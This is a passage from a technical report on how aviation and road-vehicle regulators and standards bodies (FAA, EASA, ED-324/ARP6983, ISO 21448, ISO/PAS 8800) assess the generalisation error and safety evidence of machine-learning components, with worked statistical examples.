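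Pham explained that the software standard DO-178C can be used to verify that the code carries out the network's calculations, but not that the network fits its training data or that its weights satisfy the functional requirements. Pham also wanted to replace machine-learning jargon with ordinary engineering terms, so "uncertainty in learning" became "error", the difference between the network's outputs and the correct outputs in the training data. This is easier to understand, but it covers only in-sample error.

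### The Recommended Cruise Level function

An airliner's most efficient altitude depends on conditions such as its weight, the wind and the temperature, and generally rises as the aircraft burns fuel. A conventional algorithm can calculate this altitude but needs a lot of computing power. Collins's Recommended Cruise Level (RCL) function uses a compact neural network instead. The function is at assurance level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its recommendation.

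Collins chose the function for this reason. Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry panel that it offered no new capability and that "the goal was to test the certification path itself" (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The company worked with the FAA for more than a year.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the white paper with which Collins opened the process. It covered:

- the network's design, its intended use and its ODD
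- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the training procedure with its tools and settings
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for the advisory function

The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. It applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. The network had to meet the usual level of rigour even though it was a small part of a larger system.

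The agreement covers the evidence but does not approve the equipment. Darren Cofer, who wrote this account with two co-authors, works for Collins. The account lists kinds of evidence but gives no sample sizes, error figures or confidence levels, so it is unclear whether the agreement includes a statistical limit on the error in service. Two years earlier, Cofer (2023) listed open challenges that included how to know whether there are enough training and test data, and how to assess whether the data are complete and representative.

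The low assurance level made agreement easier, because DO-178C has far fewer objectives at level D and does not require structural coverage there. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) had already argued that a learned component could satisfy the level D objectives despite the major differences between machine learning and conventional software. At level C, developers must also show that their detailed design meets the higher-level requirements. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) treats the trained networks as that design and tests them to show compliance, so its case depends much more on the quality of the test data.

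### Why a calculation is easier to check than an image

The FAA's roadmap lists three uses of machine learning to study first: solving equations quickly, recognising features in an image, and perceiving the surroundings. The cruise-level function is of the first kind, which is by far the easiest to test.

One reason is that its inputs are easy to interpret. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report written to inform FAA guidance, points out that inputs such as air temperature, airspeed and altitude correspond directly to parameters of the ODD. An engineer can easily check whether the data include heavy aircraft on hot days. A single pixel in a runway image does not correspond to any such condition.

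The conventional algorithm can also supply the right answer for any combination of inputs. Suppose the function has six inputs and engineers choose ten values of each, which gives a million combinations. If the algorithm takes one second per combination, 100 processors can calculate all the answers in less than three hours. Balduzzi and colleagues estimated that labelling a million runway images by hand would take a large team several weeks.

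Engineers can also limit the error between the tested combinations. Suppose that only weight varies, that the tested weights are 200 kilograms apart, and that neither the network's answer nor the algorithm's changes by more than half a foot per kilogram. No weight is then more than 100 kilograms from a tested one, so each answer can move by at most 50 feet. If the largest error at any tested weight is 100 feet, the error at every weight in the range is at most 200 feet. This is a worst-case limit and holds however often each weight occurs in service, so the applicant does not need a representative sample. (It applies to the calculated altitude before the system rounds it to a permitted flight level.)

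Like counting samples in cells, the method becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. It shows only that the network reproduces the algorithm, so engineers still have to justify the algorithm by conventional means. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not say whether Collins checked its network this way. A runway detector has no reference calculation, so the issue paper is weak evidence that the FAA would accept a similar argument for a vision system.

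### Six characteristics of a trained model

In technical meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model will reliably meet its requirements. It expects applicants to write requirements based on them for each system, and then to show that the deployed system meets those requirements. This focus on the finished product is also behind the FAA's reservations about the planned joint standard. The definitions below follow Bezzecchi and colleagues, and the examples are illustrations, not Collins's requirements:

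| Characteristic | Meaning | Example for a cruise-level function |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Average difference of 60 feet from the examples used in development |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | What the network recommends at a permitted weight, and at one above the maximum |
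| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | Average difference of 80 feet in new conditions |
| Level of confidence | A quantitative statistical assessment of how good the output is | 99.9% confidence in a stated limit on the average error |
| Sensitivity | The change in output when an input changes slightly | At most half a foot per kilogram |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover the domain of valid inputs | Examples for all permitted weights and temperatures |

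The list does not include the generalisation gap. But if "modelling data" means the data used in development, precision is the in-sample error and expected error is the out-of-sample error. The gap is the difference between the two, so an applicant who reports both has also provided an estimate of it.

A test-set bound can provide the expected error and the level of confidence together. Suppose all recommended altitudes lie between 25,000 and 41,000 feet, so that no error can exceed 16,000 feet. For errors with a known maximum, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin as before, multiplied by that maximum:

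margin = 16,000 × √( log(2/δ) / 2n )

With a million independent test conditions and δ = 0.001, the margin is about 31 feet. If the average error in the test is 80 feet, the applicant can state with 99.9% confidence that the average error in operation is below 111 feet. Under the FAA's characteristics, the applicant therefore provides the figure that a safety assessment needs, whereas under EASA's LM-04 the applicant provides a limit on the gap.

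The FAA's definitions are looser than this calculation because they do not require independent samples or set a minimum level of confidence. "Level of confidence" might also refer to the model's certainty about a single output, like the uncertainty estimates of Daedalean's runway extractor, which were badly wrong on unfamiliar runways. A limit on the average error is different evidence from an uncertainty estimate for one output, so an applicant would have to settle with the FAA which one is required.

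The list includes completeness but not representativeness, although the expected error depends on how representative the data are. If a network is wrong by 50 feet on light aircraft and 500 feet on heavy ones, a test set with equal numbers of each gives an average error of 275 feet. But if 90% of real flights are by heavy aircraft, the average error in service is 455 feet. Some applicants already regard representativeness as part of the task. At the panel Evans described, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation said developers must prove that their training data fully represent the operational domain, including its weather and lighting. Durand considered this hard but manageable.

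### NASA's list of evidence

Agogino and colleagues treat generalisation in more detail than the FAA's roadmap. Because nobody can sample every possible input, they conclude that an applicant can determine generalisation only empirically. The applicant compares the model's performance in training with its performance on test data, which represent operating conditions. The applicant makes this comparison for the trained model, the finished model that developers hand over for implementation, and the version that runs on the aircraft's computer.

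They also ask for "bounds" on the generalisation gap, but they mean a tolerance that the applicant sets in the requirements, whereas EASA means a limit that follows from a theorem in learning theory. For example, if the applicant allows a gap of 30 feet, a network with an average error of 60 feet in training and 80 feet in the test would pass. The tolerance has no confidence level, so a network could pass by luck unless the applicant also uses a test-set bound to plan the size of the test.

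Agogino and colleagues require the test data to be independent of the training data and to follow the same distribution, and both sets to match the intended operating environment. They also propose collecting more data once the system is in service to confirm the result.

They recognise that measures of model performance do not readily translate into safety objectives, and propose setting performance requirements so that the component fails them less often than its safety target allows. They do not say how much evidence would demonstrate this at each assurance level, leaving that for a later revision.

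They think statistical testing on samples may be enough for functions of low criticality. They consider random testing insufficient for a well-trained component, presumably because its remaining failures are too rare to turn up, and suggest adding adaptive stress testing, in which an algorithm varies the conditions in a simulator to look for failures. Like the difficult cases that EASA requests, these tests can reveal weaknesses but do not measure a failure rate.

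### Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA are also considering an alternative to the usual lists of development objectives. An applicant would argue that a product has three Overarching Properties:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- Correctness: the product does what its definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: no part of the product that the definition does not require has an unacceptable impact.

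Generalisation matters most for correctness, because foreseeable conditions include inputs that the network has never seen. Paul, Prince and colleagues, who work for GE companies, applied the three properties to neural networks in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026). The FAA sponsored the report, but it is not FAA policy. They require one data set for development and a logically independent one for qualification, both statistically related to the foreseeable operating conditions. The development and qualification teams may not use each other's data. The applicant chooses how to prove each claim, so a test-set bound would be acceptable in principle but is not compulsory.

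Their example is a hypothetical system at level A that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a camera image. The researchers used public images from a flight simulator, all of the same runway, and five existing networks. Four of the networks had learned from images taken in one kind of light, and the fifth from all four kinds. These were their combined squared errors, where lower is better:

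| Training images | Morning test | Afternoon test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Each test used about 6,600 images. A tester with only afternoon images would have found nothing wrong with the afternoon network, although its error is 21 times as large at night. A larger afternoon test would have narrowed the statistical margin without revealing the problem. Paul and colleagues regard the network trained on all four kinds of light as an example of good generalisation across conditions. Its error averages about 6.4 over all the test images, but is roughly five times as large at night as in daylight. Because every image shows the same runway, the tests don't measure how well the networks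 perform on other runways.

The researchers accept that a network may give a wrong answer for an ordinary input it has never seen, and that the network cannot detect this itself. Their argument for innocuity therefore depends on other equipment. They use three cameras, each with its own network, and require the flight management system to announce a failure if all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Like other redundant networks, these help only if they make different mistakes, and darkness could cause all three to make the same one.

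Paul and colleagues leave open how to express a network's failure probability as engineers do for conventional sensors, and how to test efficiently whether data are representative when conditions are complex. An applicant would need answers to both questions before using test results to support a claim at level A. The Overarching Properties give the applicant a structure for the argument but no new way to obtain the numbers it requires.

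### FAA policy in 2025 and 2026

The RCL issue paper remains the FAA's clearest published decision on evidence for a learned component. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw had earlier found, in *ML meets aerospace*, that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems.

American manufacturers broadly support the FAA's approach. Their trade body, the Aerospace Industries Association, argues in *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* that current certification largely suits learned AI, and that regulators should assess a model's role in the system instead of regulating the model itself. On this view, a separate requirement for generalisation bounds would be justified only if existing methods left a gap in safety. Manufacturers benefit from fewer new requirements, but the principle is also consistent with the FAA's performance-based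 rules.

The FAA is also exploring AI for its own work. According to Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*, its administrator named certification projects as one possible application in November 2026. Such tools would be for the agency's staff and would not change what an applicant must show about a network on an aircraft.

Differences between the FAA and EASA could be expensive for manufacturers that want approval from both. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that companies may have to do certification work twice, and recommend joint pilot projects and mutual acceptance of findings. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the two agencies said their leaders would regularly review certification pathways and flight-deck automation. Manufacturers can already avoid some of the duplicate work on generalisation. A planned test on independent, representative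 data would give the FAA an expected error with a level of confidence, and the same result could support the test-based bound that EASA accepts under Issue 02.

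## The ED-324/ARP6983 standard

EASA and the FAA both accept DO-178C for conventional software, and manufacturers want a similar shared standard for machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE have been working on one since 2019 in a joint committee, called G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE. Its members come from industry, aviation authorities and universities. The standard will be called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. In early December 2026 it was still a draft.

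### From the statement of concerns to Draft 7

The committee's first publication was the 2021 statement of concerns. SAE International describes it as a gap analysis, meant to explain why existing standards could not reliably cover machine learning before the committee wrote a new one. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's presentation at an August 2025 FAA meeting, lists problems with requirements, human review and traceability. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the statement also covered whether training data are sufficient and how conventional systems should handle uncertainty in a learned component's output.

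The committee then drew up a list of learning assurance objectives. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared an early version of this list with other standards and guidelines and found that only three of them covered more than half of it. Kaakai is one of the committee's chairs, and comparing other standards against the committee's own list was likely to favour writing a new standard.

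The committee took longer to agree than it expected. SAE Update (2024) reported that the committee had spent several years resolving "conflicting views", and that about 40 members met in Brazil in December 2023, with more than 100 others online, to work on draft 5B. SAE's first ballot, on a later draft, ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited further comments from August to mid-September.

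The planned publication date also moved. In mid-2024, *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) gave it as the second quarter of 2025. By August 2025, the committee was planning a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. Neither body appears to have announced the result of that ballot, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June, still listed the standard as under development. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports a new target of 31 December 2026, as of October. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives the same date and lists the next meeting for 7 December, which leaves little time for further changes.

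The details below come from Draft 7, which the committee presented in 2025, and from engineers who have applied it. The final text may differ.

### Scope of the first issue

The first issue covers models that learn from labelled examples before approval and do not change in service. It applies to aircraft with or without a crew on board, and to ground equipment for air traffic management. Applicants can use it only when the safety assessment requires no more than assurance level C, or the air-traffic equivalents AL 3 and SWAL 2. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

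EASA has the same upper limit, but also accepts unsupervised learning up to level D. This difference affects the system that engineers from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA describe in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*. One network estimates the helicopter's weight, and a second model detects inputs unlike the training data. The second model learns without labels, so the draft covers only the estimator.

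The committee has left human factors and information security to separate reports. It plans to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in a second issue.

### Data quality and the division into sets

Draft 7 builds on the W-shaped process. The first V, the machine learning development life cycle, contains five processes: requirements and architecture, data management, model design, validation, and verification. Validation here means checking that the requirements are right and is unrelated to the validation set. In verification, engineers check the data and the trained model against those requirements.

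The fullest public example of the data process comes from three Airbus Defence and Space engineers, de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*. They applied the draft to a hypothetical level D system that finds F-15s and F-16s in camera images from a tanker aircraft during aerial refuelling. They worked from the system's requirements down to the data:

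1. The system must work in clear and cloudy skies.
2. The ML constituent must therefore work in four lighting conditions: sunny mornings, cloudy mornings, sunny afternoons and cloudy afternoons.
3. Each condition must make up 25% of the training set, the validation set and the test set for generalisation. Developers classify the lighting by average brightness and record it with each image.

The engineers chose the percentages as illustrations. They make the data balanced but not necessarily representative. If most refuelling took place under cloud, the data set would fail the verification process's separate check for representativeness. The applicant could still use it by weighting each condition's result by how often that condition occurs.

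De Cacqueray and colleagues divide the test data into three sets. The first measures generalisation on ordinary unseen images. The second measures robustness, for instance when the refuelling boom hides part of the aircraft. The third measures how well the model estimates its own uncertainty. In their second example, a drone that recognises military targets, decoys make up 10% of the generalisation set and 40% of the robustness set. Because the sets are separate, testers can include many hard cases without distorting the estimate of average performance.

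They also require that each image belong to only one set. Like EASA's similar rule, this does not make the sets independent, because some images are frames from flight-test videos. Keeping all the frames from each flight in the same set would be safer. Other images come from a simulator, because there are too few real ones to cover the ODD. A test on simulated images measures performance in the simulator, so the applicant needs separate evidence that real images give similar results.

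### Test performance instead of a bound

According to the helicopter engineers, generalisation in the draft means that the ML constituent meets its performance requirements on any out-of-sample data. De Cacqueray and colleagues verify this by running the detector on the generalisation set and comparing its score with a required minimum. The published accounts of the draft mention no required generalisation bound or confidence interval, so performance on separate test data appears to be enough.

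The helicopter engineers thought a finite test set was not enough, so they added a confidence interval of their own. Their network estimates weight at take-off from about 12 seconds of data on 14 flight parameters, such as speed and engine power. They assumed the function was at level C. They required the network's average error on the test set to be below 3% of the maximum take-off weight. They also required at least 99% confidence that the average error over the whole ODD would be within 5% of the average test error, and so at most 3.15% of the maximum take-off weight.

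If the average error in repeated samples follows a normal distribution, the number of test samples needed is

n > ( 2.576 · σ / (0.05 · MAE) )²

where MAE is the average size of the error, σ is the spread of the error sizes, and 2.576 is the value for 99% confidence. The engineers calculated that they needed more than 1,811 samples, which corresponds to a spread of about 0.83 times the average error. They had 2,110.

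The average error in the test was 1.9%. The engineers found the confidence interval by bootstrapping, which meant drawing 10,000 random samples from the test errors and averaging each one. The interval's upper limit was below 2%, well within the requirement.

Bootstrapping is approximate and can miss rare, large errors absent from the test set. Hoeffding's inequality allows for such errors but gives a much wider margin. If the estimate could be wrong by as much as half the maximum take-off weight, the margin for 2,110 samples would be about 1.8 percentage points. The upper limit would then be 3.7%, and the estimator would fail. With the same average error, the estimator would need about 4,240 samples to pass. Both methods also assume independent samples, so many take-offs by the same few helicopters would provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

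The three approaches compare as follows:

| Source | What the applicant shows | Statistical confidence |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's Issue 02 (LM-04) | A bound on the gap between training error and error in service | The applicant proposes it |
| Draft 7 of ED-324/ARP6983 | Required performance on out-of-sample data | None reported |
| Helicopter weight estimator | Average error in service close to the test result | At least 99%, added by the engineers |

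The draft addresses the error itself rather than the generalization gap, but without a confidence level, a model can pass by chance. For example, a detector that may be wrong on at most 3% of images would pass with 25 errors in 1,000 images (2.5%), even though the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3.5%.

Applicants can also use mathematical proofs for some objectives. In *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, a 2026 conference talk for Collins Aerospace, Kirov expects these formal methods to play a large role. The helicopter engineers used a proof to show that no permitted input can take the network's internal calculations outside their specified ranges. This rules out one kind of software failure but does not show that the estimated weight is right.

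### Development process or finished model

The FAA takes part in the committee's work and agrees that existing standards leave a gap. But Bezzecchi and colleagues report the agency's concern that the draft emphasizes development processes over evaluation of the deployed model. The FAA would rather assess the deployed system against its six characteristics, which include expected error and level of confidence.

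The committee argued in its presentation to the FAA that the process objectives limit development errors and unintended behaviour, and become more demanding as the possible effect on safety grows. The limit to level C and the exclusion of online learning reduce the remaining risk. The committee also called its approach performance-based, because "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". In its view, a deployed model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

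This last point does not answer the FAA's concern. A detector can be "correct" in this sense while being wrong on 2% of images, if its requirements allow 3%. Whether its error rate stays below 3% in service is a statistical question, and the answer depends on the number and choice of test samples. If the safety claim depends on performance thresholds, the standard needs a rule for when test results are strong enough to show that a model meets them.

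The committee is right, though, that testing the finished model is not enough. If copies of the training images have leaked into the test set, the model will do well in the test whatever its real quality, and only checks on the data process are likely to reveal the leak. Both approaches also depend on a correct ODD. De Cacqueray and colleagues point out that a military customer may keep details of its missions secret, so developers may train and test a model for the wrong conditions.

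The two sides may be closer in practice than the dispute suggests. The draft includes verification of the constituent after implementation, and Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers must integrate the model into the larger system or software before they can check whether it has kept its performance. The helicopter engineers required the deployed network's output to match the trained network's bit for bit. They compared the two on the test set in nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format, and eight matched exactly. The ninth rounded differently because it combined multiplication and addition in a single step. Where the outputs match, the trained model's test result also applies to the deployed one. Adding a confidence level to that result would meet much of the FAA's request.

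### EASA's conditions for recognition

EASA is more concerned about timing, because it wants the standard to support RMT.0742, its rulemaking task on AI in aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had still not published its responses as of September. If the standard is delayed again, EASA may have to finish the first set of rules without it.

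Bezzecchi and colleagues list three conditions that EASA has set for recognising the standard:

- It must continue to apply to both product certification and air traffic management.
- It must continue to cover the whole technical process for ML constituents and models.
- It must reflect a wide range of industry practice, based on several use cases and on experience from research and certification projects.

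The third condition may be the hardest to meet on time. The committee had planned to publish its report on use cases in the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE's target is now June 2027.

None of the conditions mentions a generalisation bound. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) expects EASA to recognise the standard as a means of compliance with its future rules. If EASA recognised it without additions, an applicant could show generalisation through test performance and would not need the bound in LM-04. EASA could instead recognise the standard and ask for a bound or a confidence level separately. If the FAA did not recognise the standard, a manufacturer that had followed it for European approval would still have to agree on its evidence with the FAA for each project.

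## ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles

EASA and the committee behind ED-324/ARP6983 both confine learned components to assurance level C and below. By contrast, cars already use neural networks for tasks in which a single mistake can kill someone, such as detecting pedestrians and other vehicles. The main standards for these systems come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, and ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI.

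### Hazards without faults

Suppose a car's emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a motorway. The hardware is working and the software may have no bugs, but the system isn't accurate enough to recognise that sign in that light. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), includes a similar example. ISO calls the circumstances that lead to the mistake a triggering condition, and the limited accuracy a performance insufficiency. If developers forgot to include uncommon road signs in the specification, the problem is an insufficiency of specification. The safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, means the absence of unreasonable risk from either kind of insufficiency.

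ISO 26262 does not cover such cases because it treats the intended behaviour as safe and addresses only departures from it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with potholes. If no requirement covers potholes, a car that hits one at speed has not malfunctioned, so the ISO 26262 analysis will not lead to any protection against potholes.

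Werling and colleagues describe how BMW developed its first Level 3 system, which drives itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h but can ask the driver to take over. They found a deeper conflict between ISO 26262 and camera or radar perception. Developers following the standard are expected to correct every error they find. But if a system has to detect pedestrians within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre, intensive testing will always reveal some failures. Developers therefore have to show that such failures are rare enough.

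### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The examples here are illustrations:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses in daylight and the car stops | Area 2: tests show that the car misses pedestrians in fog |
| Unknown | Area 4: nobody thought of a carnival float, but the car avoids it | Area 3: nobody thought of a lorry with mirrored doors, and the car does not detect it |

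Developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. When a test drive reveals the problem with the mirrored lorry, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. If developers then add a radar that detects the lorry reliably, the scenario moves to area 1. They can also restrict the function, for example by preventing the car from driving itself in fog.

Developers can write specific tests for area 2, but not for area 3, because nobody knows what to test. Instead, they can drive the car extensively under ordinary conditions and estimate the remaining risk from the hazards it meets. ISO 21448 depends most on statistics for this estimate.

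The developer first uses traffic statistics to set an acceptance criterion, such as no more than one accident in a certain number of kilometres. The developer then sets a validation target, a value used to argue that the car meets the criterion. One of ISO's examples is an endurance run of a given number of hours without hazardous behaviour. ISO calls for "a sufficient level of confidence" but does not define it as a percentage, just as EASA leaves ε and δ to the applicant.

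### From a validation target to a distance

One possible acceptance criterion is that a driverless car must cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers do. RAND, an American research institute, based its figure for human drivers on 2013, when 32,719 people died on American roads. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, so the rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a 2016 RAND calculation that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. At the human rate, there would be about three deaths on average over that distance, and a 5% chance of none. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

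Any death during the test increases the distance. If deaths occur independently, the calculation gives:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 965 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

It takes much longer to show that driverless cars are somewhat safer than human drivers. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND figure of five billion miles for a 20% improvement. Human drivers would cause about 54.5 deaths over that distance, and the safer fleet about 43.6. The fleet's total would typically vary by 6.6 through chance, so the difference of 10.9 is only just large enough for 95% confidence. The paper criticises this use of the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. It also cites a Volvo model in which it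 takes five billion miles to show a 50% improvement, so the required distance depends heavily on the modelling assumptions as well as on the safety of the cars.

Validation is far easier when a driver supervises the system. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping function that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours because the driver can normally correct it. About 3,000 failure-free hours would show with 95% confidence that the function meets this limit. Ten test cars driving eight hours a day could finish in less than six weeks.

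### What driverless fleets can show

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025, since updated), a paper by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, reports that the American company Waymo had recorded more than 100 million autonomous miles by early 2026. Waymo has continued to drive, so its total for late 2026 is higher.

One hundred million miles of driving is too few to show that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Even with no deaths over that distance, the 95% upper confidence limit on the death rate would be about 3 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about one chance in three of driving that far without a death. At 200 million miles without a death, the upper limit would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, still above the human rate.

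The same distance can be enough to show a lower injury rate, because injuries are much more common than deaths. RAND's baseline is 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. If a fleet had 62 or fewer over that distance, its 95% upper limit would be below 77. This calculation slightly favors the fleet, because it treats injuries as independent even though one crash can injure several people. Fewer injuries do not prove fewer deaths, since a fleet could avoid many minor low-speed collisions and still handle a few high-speed situations badly.

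Abbaspour and colleagues also report that Tesla has collected more than nine billion miles of supervised driving data. This is more than RAND's five billion, but the drivers were there to correct the system. The crash rate over those miles therefore measures the safety of the system and driver together, not how safely the car would drive alone.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, the safety researcher Phil Koopman warned against comparing a fleet's low-risk driving with human averages that include high-risk conditions. For example, if human drivers cause 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles on the roads the fleet uses, the fleet needs about 500 million miles without a death, not 275 million. Koopman also objected to baselines that count only certain crashes, such as those for which the driver was mostly at fault. If the human figure includes everyone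 who died, the driverless figure must include people who died in crashes that another driver caused.

Koopman added that net failure rates can hide areas of concentrated risk. A fleet could kill more cyclists than human drivers do and still have a lower overall death rate if it saved enough car occupants. An average generalisation error can hide concentrated risk in the same way.

The calculation also assumes that the driving system stays the same throughout. If the company changes the networks every few months, the total distance covers many versions, and the current one may have driven only a small part of it. The company can use the earlier miles if it has separate evidence that the new version is no worse.

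Ladkin (2025), replying to Koopman, was disappointed that RAND's paper did not mention aerospace research done almost 25 years earlier by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini.

### Testing by scenario

Werling and colleagues call it the "Approval Trap" when a company builds a system first and then needs a large fleet and many years of driving to show that it is safe. In scenario-based testing, developers avoid part of this driving by estimating separately how often a dangerous situation occurs per hour and how likely the car is to fail in it. Multiplying the two gives the failure rate per hour.

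Suppose a company accepts one collision per 10 million hours from cars cutting in too closely, and its records show one such cut-in every 50 hours. The system may then fail in at most one of every 200,000 cut-ins. Demonstrating this through ordinary driving would take about 30 million hours without a collision. Testing only the cut-ins would take about 600,000 trials without a failure. If each trial lasts ten seconds, a simulator could run them all in less than 1,700 hours of simulated driving.

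The saving is real, but the result depends on several assumptions:

- The company knows how often cut-ins happen.
- The simulated cut-ins have the same mix of speeds, gaps and weather as real ones.
- The simulated sensors make the same kinds of mistakes as the real ones.
- The company has found all the scenarios that contribute much to the risk.

The last assumption is the hardest to check, and Werling and colleagues accept that no method can guarantee a complete list of hazardous scenarios. Scenario-based testing therefore greatly reduces the driving needed for area 2 of ISO 21448 but provides little evidence about area 3. Some ordinary driving is still necessary before and after approval.

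### BMW's use of redundancy and simulation

Developers can reduce the data further by using what they know about the system's design. In one of the examples from Werling and colleagues, a car has a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner), and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. The researchers estimate each sensor's failure probability as

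p = (failures + 1) / (encounters + 2)

This Bayesian estimate stays above zero even when no failure has occurred. The estimated probability of missing a pedestrian is about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 for the three sensors. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Without taking the design into account, developers would need about 100,000 encounters with no failure to reach the same estimate, so using the design reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

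The estimate is an average over the possible values of the failure probabilities, not a 95% limit. Using each sensor's 95% upper limit in the same calculation gives about 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, nearly six times as high. The assumption that the sensors fail independently matters even more. If the same cause hides one pedestrian in 10,000 from two sensors, the failure probability rises to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and 1,000 encounters would probably not include any such case.

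BMW's framework includes measures against shared failures, such as using different kinds of sensors and training their networks on independent data sets. Werling and colleagues still warn that radar and lidar can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from its background, and they recommend modelling such shared causes of failure explicitly.

They then combine the sensor failures with traffic conditions in a simulation. In another example, a car from the next lane partly blocks the road ahead. Showing by repetition alone that the system is safe enough would take about two million test-track trials. The researchers instead assume 1,000 trials, with conditions drawn at random from a distribution based on customers' cars, and use the results to model the sensors. They simulate 100,000 encounters and find a probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. At one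 encounter every 50 hours, this is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than seven times the human rate for all scenarios combined. They therefore limit how much faster the car may travel than traffic in the next lane.

Werling and colleagues chose these numbers for clarity, not realism, so they do not show how safe BMW's car is. The simulated injury probability has a 95% margin of error of about 19%, which covers only the chance variation between simulation runs. Simulating ten million encounters would cut that margin by a factor of ten but would not show that the simulated sensors behave like real ones.

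The researchers require validation on data that developers have not used, and recommend restricting developers' access to it. They found that their statistical methods work largely the same way for learned and conventional components.

### The assurance argument in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448 applies to functions that must interpret their surroundings, whether or not they use machine learning. In December 2024, ISO added a specification for AI in particular, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). PAS stands for publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO can issue before a full international standard is ready. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI that does not observe the road, such as a network that optimises an engine.

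Developers begin with AI safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources from which ISO recommends deriving them, including the function's requirements, the safety requirements assigned to the AI system, the definition of its inputs, safety analyses, and weaknesses that appear in operation. For example, a requirement that a car avoid hitting pedestrians could lead to a requirement that its detector miss no more than one in 10,000 pedestrians within 50 metres. This could in turn lead to a requirement for enough images of pedestrians at night.

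ISO does not state how good a detector has to be. It says that giving detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk is "not possible", because applications differ so much and the technology is changing quickly. Instead, each project has to produce an assurance argument, which connects a safety claim to its evidence. ISO describes safety-related properties of AI systems that developers can use in this argument.

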